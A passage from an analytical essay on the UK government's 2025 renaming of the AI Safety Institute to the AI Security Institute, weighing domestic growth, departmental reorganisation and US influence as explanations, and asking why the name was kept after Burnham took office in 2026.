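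The agreement was mainly about the uses of AI. The two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also intended to look at scientific research, support for start-ups and the security of the supply chain for advanced AI. Officials would use Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models, to inform innovation policy. The institute appears in one paragraph, on continuing joint research into the capabilities and "security risks" of AI systems.

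Neither side took on any legal obligation. Meyer noted that the announcement mentioned no financial terms and that the government wanted similar agreements with other companies. The agreement did lead to practical work. Anthropic later announced that the technology department had chosen it to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant would begin by helping people look for jobs.

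Ministers announced the agreement and the new name together, presenting the institute as part of a programme for growth. But the agreement did not depend on the new name, since Anthropic had been working with the institute under the old one. The company was not averse to the word "safety" either, and promised on its page about the GOV.UK project that its approach "puts safety first". Other investors may have felt differently, but Anthropic's case is poor evidence that the word kept investment away.

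### How a minister can rename the institute

Kyle said in Munich, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute." He needed no vote in Parliament because the institute was part of his own department and no Act had established it. Sunak's government had also created it by announcement, as Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* reported.

If Parliament had written the institute's name into the planned AI law, a minister would normally have needed further legislation, or a power in that law, to change it. Ministers who expected to legislate soon therefore had a reason to settle the name first. This might help to explain why Kyle changed the name early in 2025, but he did not give it as a reason, and his government was reported at the time to be postponing the law.

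The government does not appear to have published the cost of the renaming, but a much larger project gives a rough upper limit. The junior technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that outside agencies had received £532,000 for redesigning the GOV.UK brand (Murray (2025), in *Electronic Government*). That sum is less than 1% of the institute's current annual budget, and the institute could keep the initials AISI. The renaming probably hurt the government more politically than financially, because Kyle had to answer critics who thought the government was abandoning research on bias.

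Because the name was easy to change, ministers did not need a strong motive to change it. This makes the cause harder to identify, since a modest hope of attracting investors or a modest wish to please Washington could have been enough.

### Other renamings in the same department

British ministers often rename public bodies without a change of government. The closest precedent is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2018 and later made part of the technology department. It became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on 6 February 2024, while Sunak was still prime minister. Officials said in a government news story, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission", and they connected the unit's work with the department's wider aim of sustaining economic growth.

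Kyle's announcement a year later followed the same pattern. Each renaming removed a word associated with caution, first "ethics" and then "safety", and each time the government said that the new name described the existing work better. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (Murray, 2025), an answer given in October 2025 to a question about the unit's remit, says that the remit "did not change" as a result of the rebrand.

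This precedent is the best evidence for the domestic explanation. British ministers cannot have dropped "ethics" to satisfy Trump, because in February 2024 Biden was president and his administration was promoting AI safety. They evidently did not need American encouragement to replace a cautious-sounding name with one better suited to growth.

UKAuthority reported that Donelan stopped using the name "Office for AI" for one of the department's teams at the same time. Not counting that change, the department renamed its AI bodies four times between September 2023 and February 2025, including the two changes that produced the AI Safety Institute. A new name needs less explanation there than it would in a department that seldom changes names.

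Kyle's officials were also reorganising the department's AI work in the weeks before Munich. On 22 January 2025 they announced that other teams would absorb the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, less than a year after it took that name. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) attributes the change to the department's expanded digital service and new AI Opportunities Unit. Kyle renamed the institute 23 days later, possibly as part of the same reorganisation. That would be a domestic reason for changing the name in early 2025, though it would not explain the choice of week.

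The reorganisation also weakens his answer to critics of the decision on bias. A month after officials broke up the unit that began as his department's centre for data ethics, he assured Parliament that other parts of the department would deal with bias.

### Why "security" and not "innovation"

The renaming of the data ethics centre also exposes a weakness in the growth explanation. When ministers wanted that body to sound helpful to business, they put "adoption" in its name. Kyle could have done something similar. On the day of his speech, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that he should have created an "AI Solutions Institute", a global centre for good practice in using AI. She thought the new name achieved little, because the institute had always concentrated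 mainly on extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats.

Her proposal would have required a different organisation. The institute's scientists look for dangerous capabilities and ways past safeguards, so "solutions" or "innovation" would have described their work badly. Ministers had also assigned other teams to promote AI. The AI Opportunities Unit was responsible for carrying out the action plan, and a new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement with Anthropic. If Kyle wanted to drop "safety" but keep the testing programme, he needed another word for protection, and "security" was the obvious choice.

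"Security" was also central to Labour's language. In the manifesto, Starmer wrote of an "age of insecurity" and named national security, secure borders and economic stability as the foundations of all the party's plans. The government repeated this in the Plan for Change and included "rapid technological acceleration" among the causes of growing threats to the country. Ministers could therefore have taken the word from their own programme rather than from Washington, Paris or GCHQ.

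Kyle kept using "security" in this wider sense. In June 2025, talking mostly about jobs, skills and investment in poorer regions, he spoke of creating "opportunity and security for all" through AI (Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's speech at Giant Ideas*). The word was unusually convenient for a government that wanted people to accept rapid technological change, because a Labour minister could use it to reassure workers as well as defence officials.

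But Labour had used this language since before the election, when it was also promising to make AI safe. That language explains why "security" appealed to Kyle as a replacement for "safety", but not why he decided to replace "safety" in the first place.

The growth agenda also fails to explain why Kyle said that the institute would not look into freedom of speech. Investors in data centres had no obvious reason to ask for that assurance. One possible reason is domestic. Kyle was also responsible for online safety law, where "safety" did involve rules about what people could post. In an interview before the American election, he told Fraser, in *Peter Kyle*, that he took "a very different view on free speech than Elon Musk does" and that free speech did not include a right to harm others. He may have wanted to make clear that the institute had no part in that argument. However, Musk was campaigning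 for Trump at the time and American Republicans shared his complaints, so this motive is hard to separate from a wish to reassure Washington.

### A delayed effect of the election?

Labour's victory in July 2024 might still have caused the renaming seven months later, as a late step in a programme that began with the election. Kyle commissioned the action plan in his first weeks, received it in the winter and renamed the institute a month after publishing it. In the press release, officials twice said the announcement came "just weeks" after the plan.

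The sequence is plausible, but Kyle had several earlier chances to rename the institute. Ministers announced plans for its future in July and November 2024 and again in January 2025, and kept the name each time. Clifford's recommendation on the institute did not include a new name either.

Kyle's attitude to companies also seems to have changed. He told Fraser in the autumn of 2024 that access to the British economy was "a privilege", and that companies had to make their products safe before releasing them. In Munich he stressed the government's partnerships with AI companies and promised that testing would not block innovation. He could have held both views, since he was optimistic about AI in the interview too. But the emphasis changed after the election that brought Labour to power, so that election cannot explain it.

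The delayed-election explanation can show at most that Labour's victory was a necessary condition for the renaming. The victory put Kyle in charge of the institute and made growth the government's main aim. Explaining why he changed his mind about the name, if he had ever thought about it before, still requires something that happened between the summer and February.

Ministers kept using the word "safety" afterwards. In January 2026 Starmer wrote in the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* that AI had to support growth "while upholding the highest standards of safety". He evidently still saw no conflict between growth and safety a year after launching the plan.

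### The test of July 2026

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, which provides a second test of the domestic explanation. Ball contrasts Starmer's emphasis on growth, which was to depend partly on AI, with Burnham's early priorities: the cost of living, more power for the regions and the funding of social care. If the institute's name had depended closely on Starmer's economic programme, Burnham would have had less reason to keep it.

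Burnham was willing to change names. In the reorganisation that moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, he turned the Department for Business and Trade into the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The UK government said the longer name would "signify our global leadership in science and innovation". The culture department regained "Digital" in its title, but the institute kept its name.

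However, this is a fairly weak test of Burnham's preferences. He belonged to the same party as Starmer and had not given up on growth, since officials expected his new AI Taskforce to find economic opportunities. He was also rearranging whole departments and may never have considered the name of one research institute.

A minister could still change the name by announcement, but doing so had also become more disruptive. By July 2026 the institute had been the AI Security Institute for 17 months, longer than it had been the AI Safety Institute. Its staff had published research and made agreements under the new name. The two governments had also used it in their technology agreement of September 2025, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom. A second change would have forced partners to learn another name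 during a reorganisation that was already disrupting their work. One consultant told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October.

Restoring the word "safety" would also have drawn attention to the original decision. Journalists would have asked whether Burnham was rejecting Kyle's policy, reviving research on bias or distancing himself from Washington.

In November, Burnham made AI safety a priority without restoring the word "safety" to the institute's title. His decision to keep the name is therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of changing an established name than of Kyle's reasons for choosing it.
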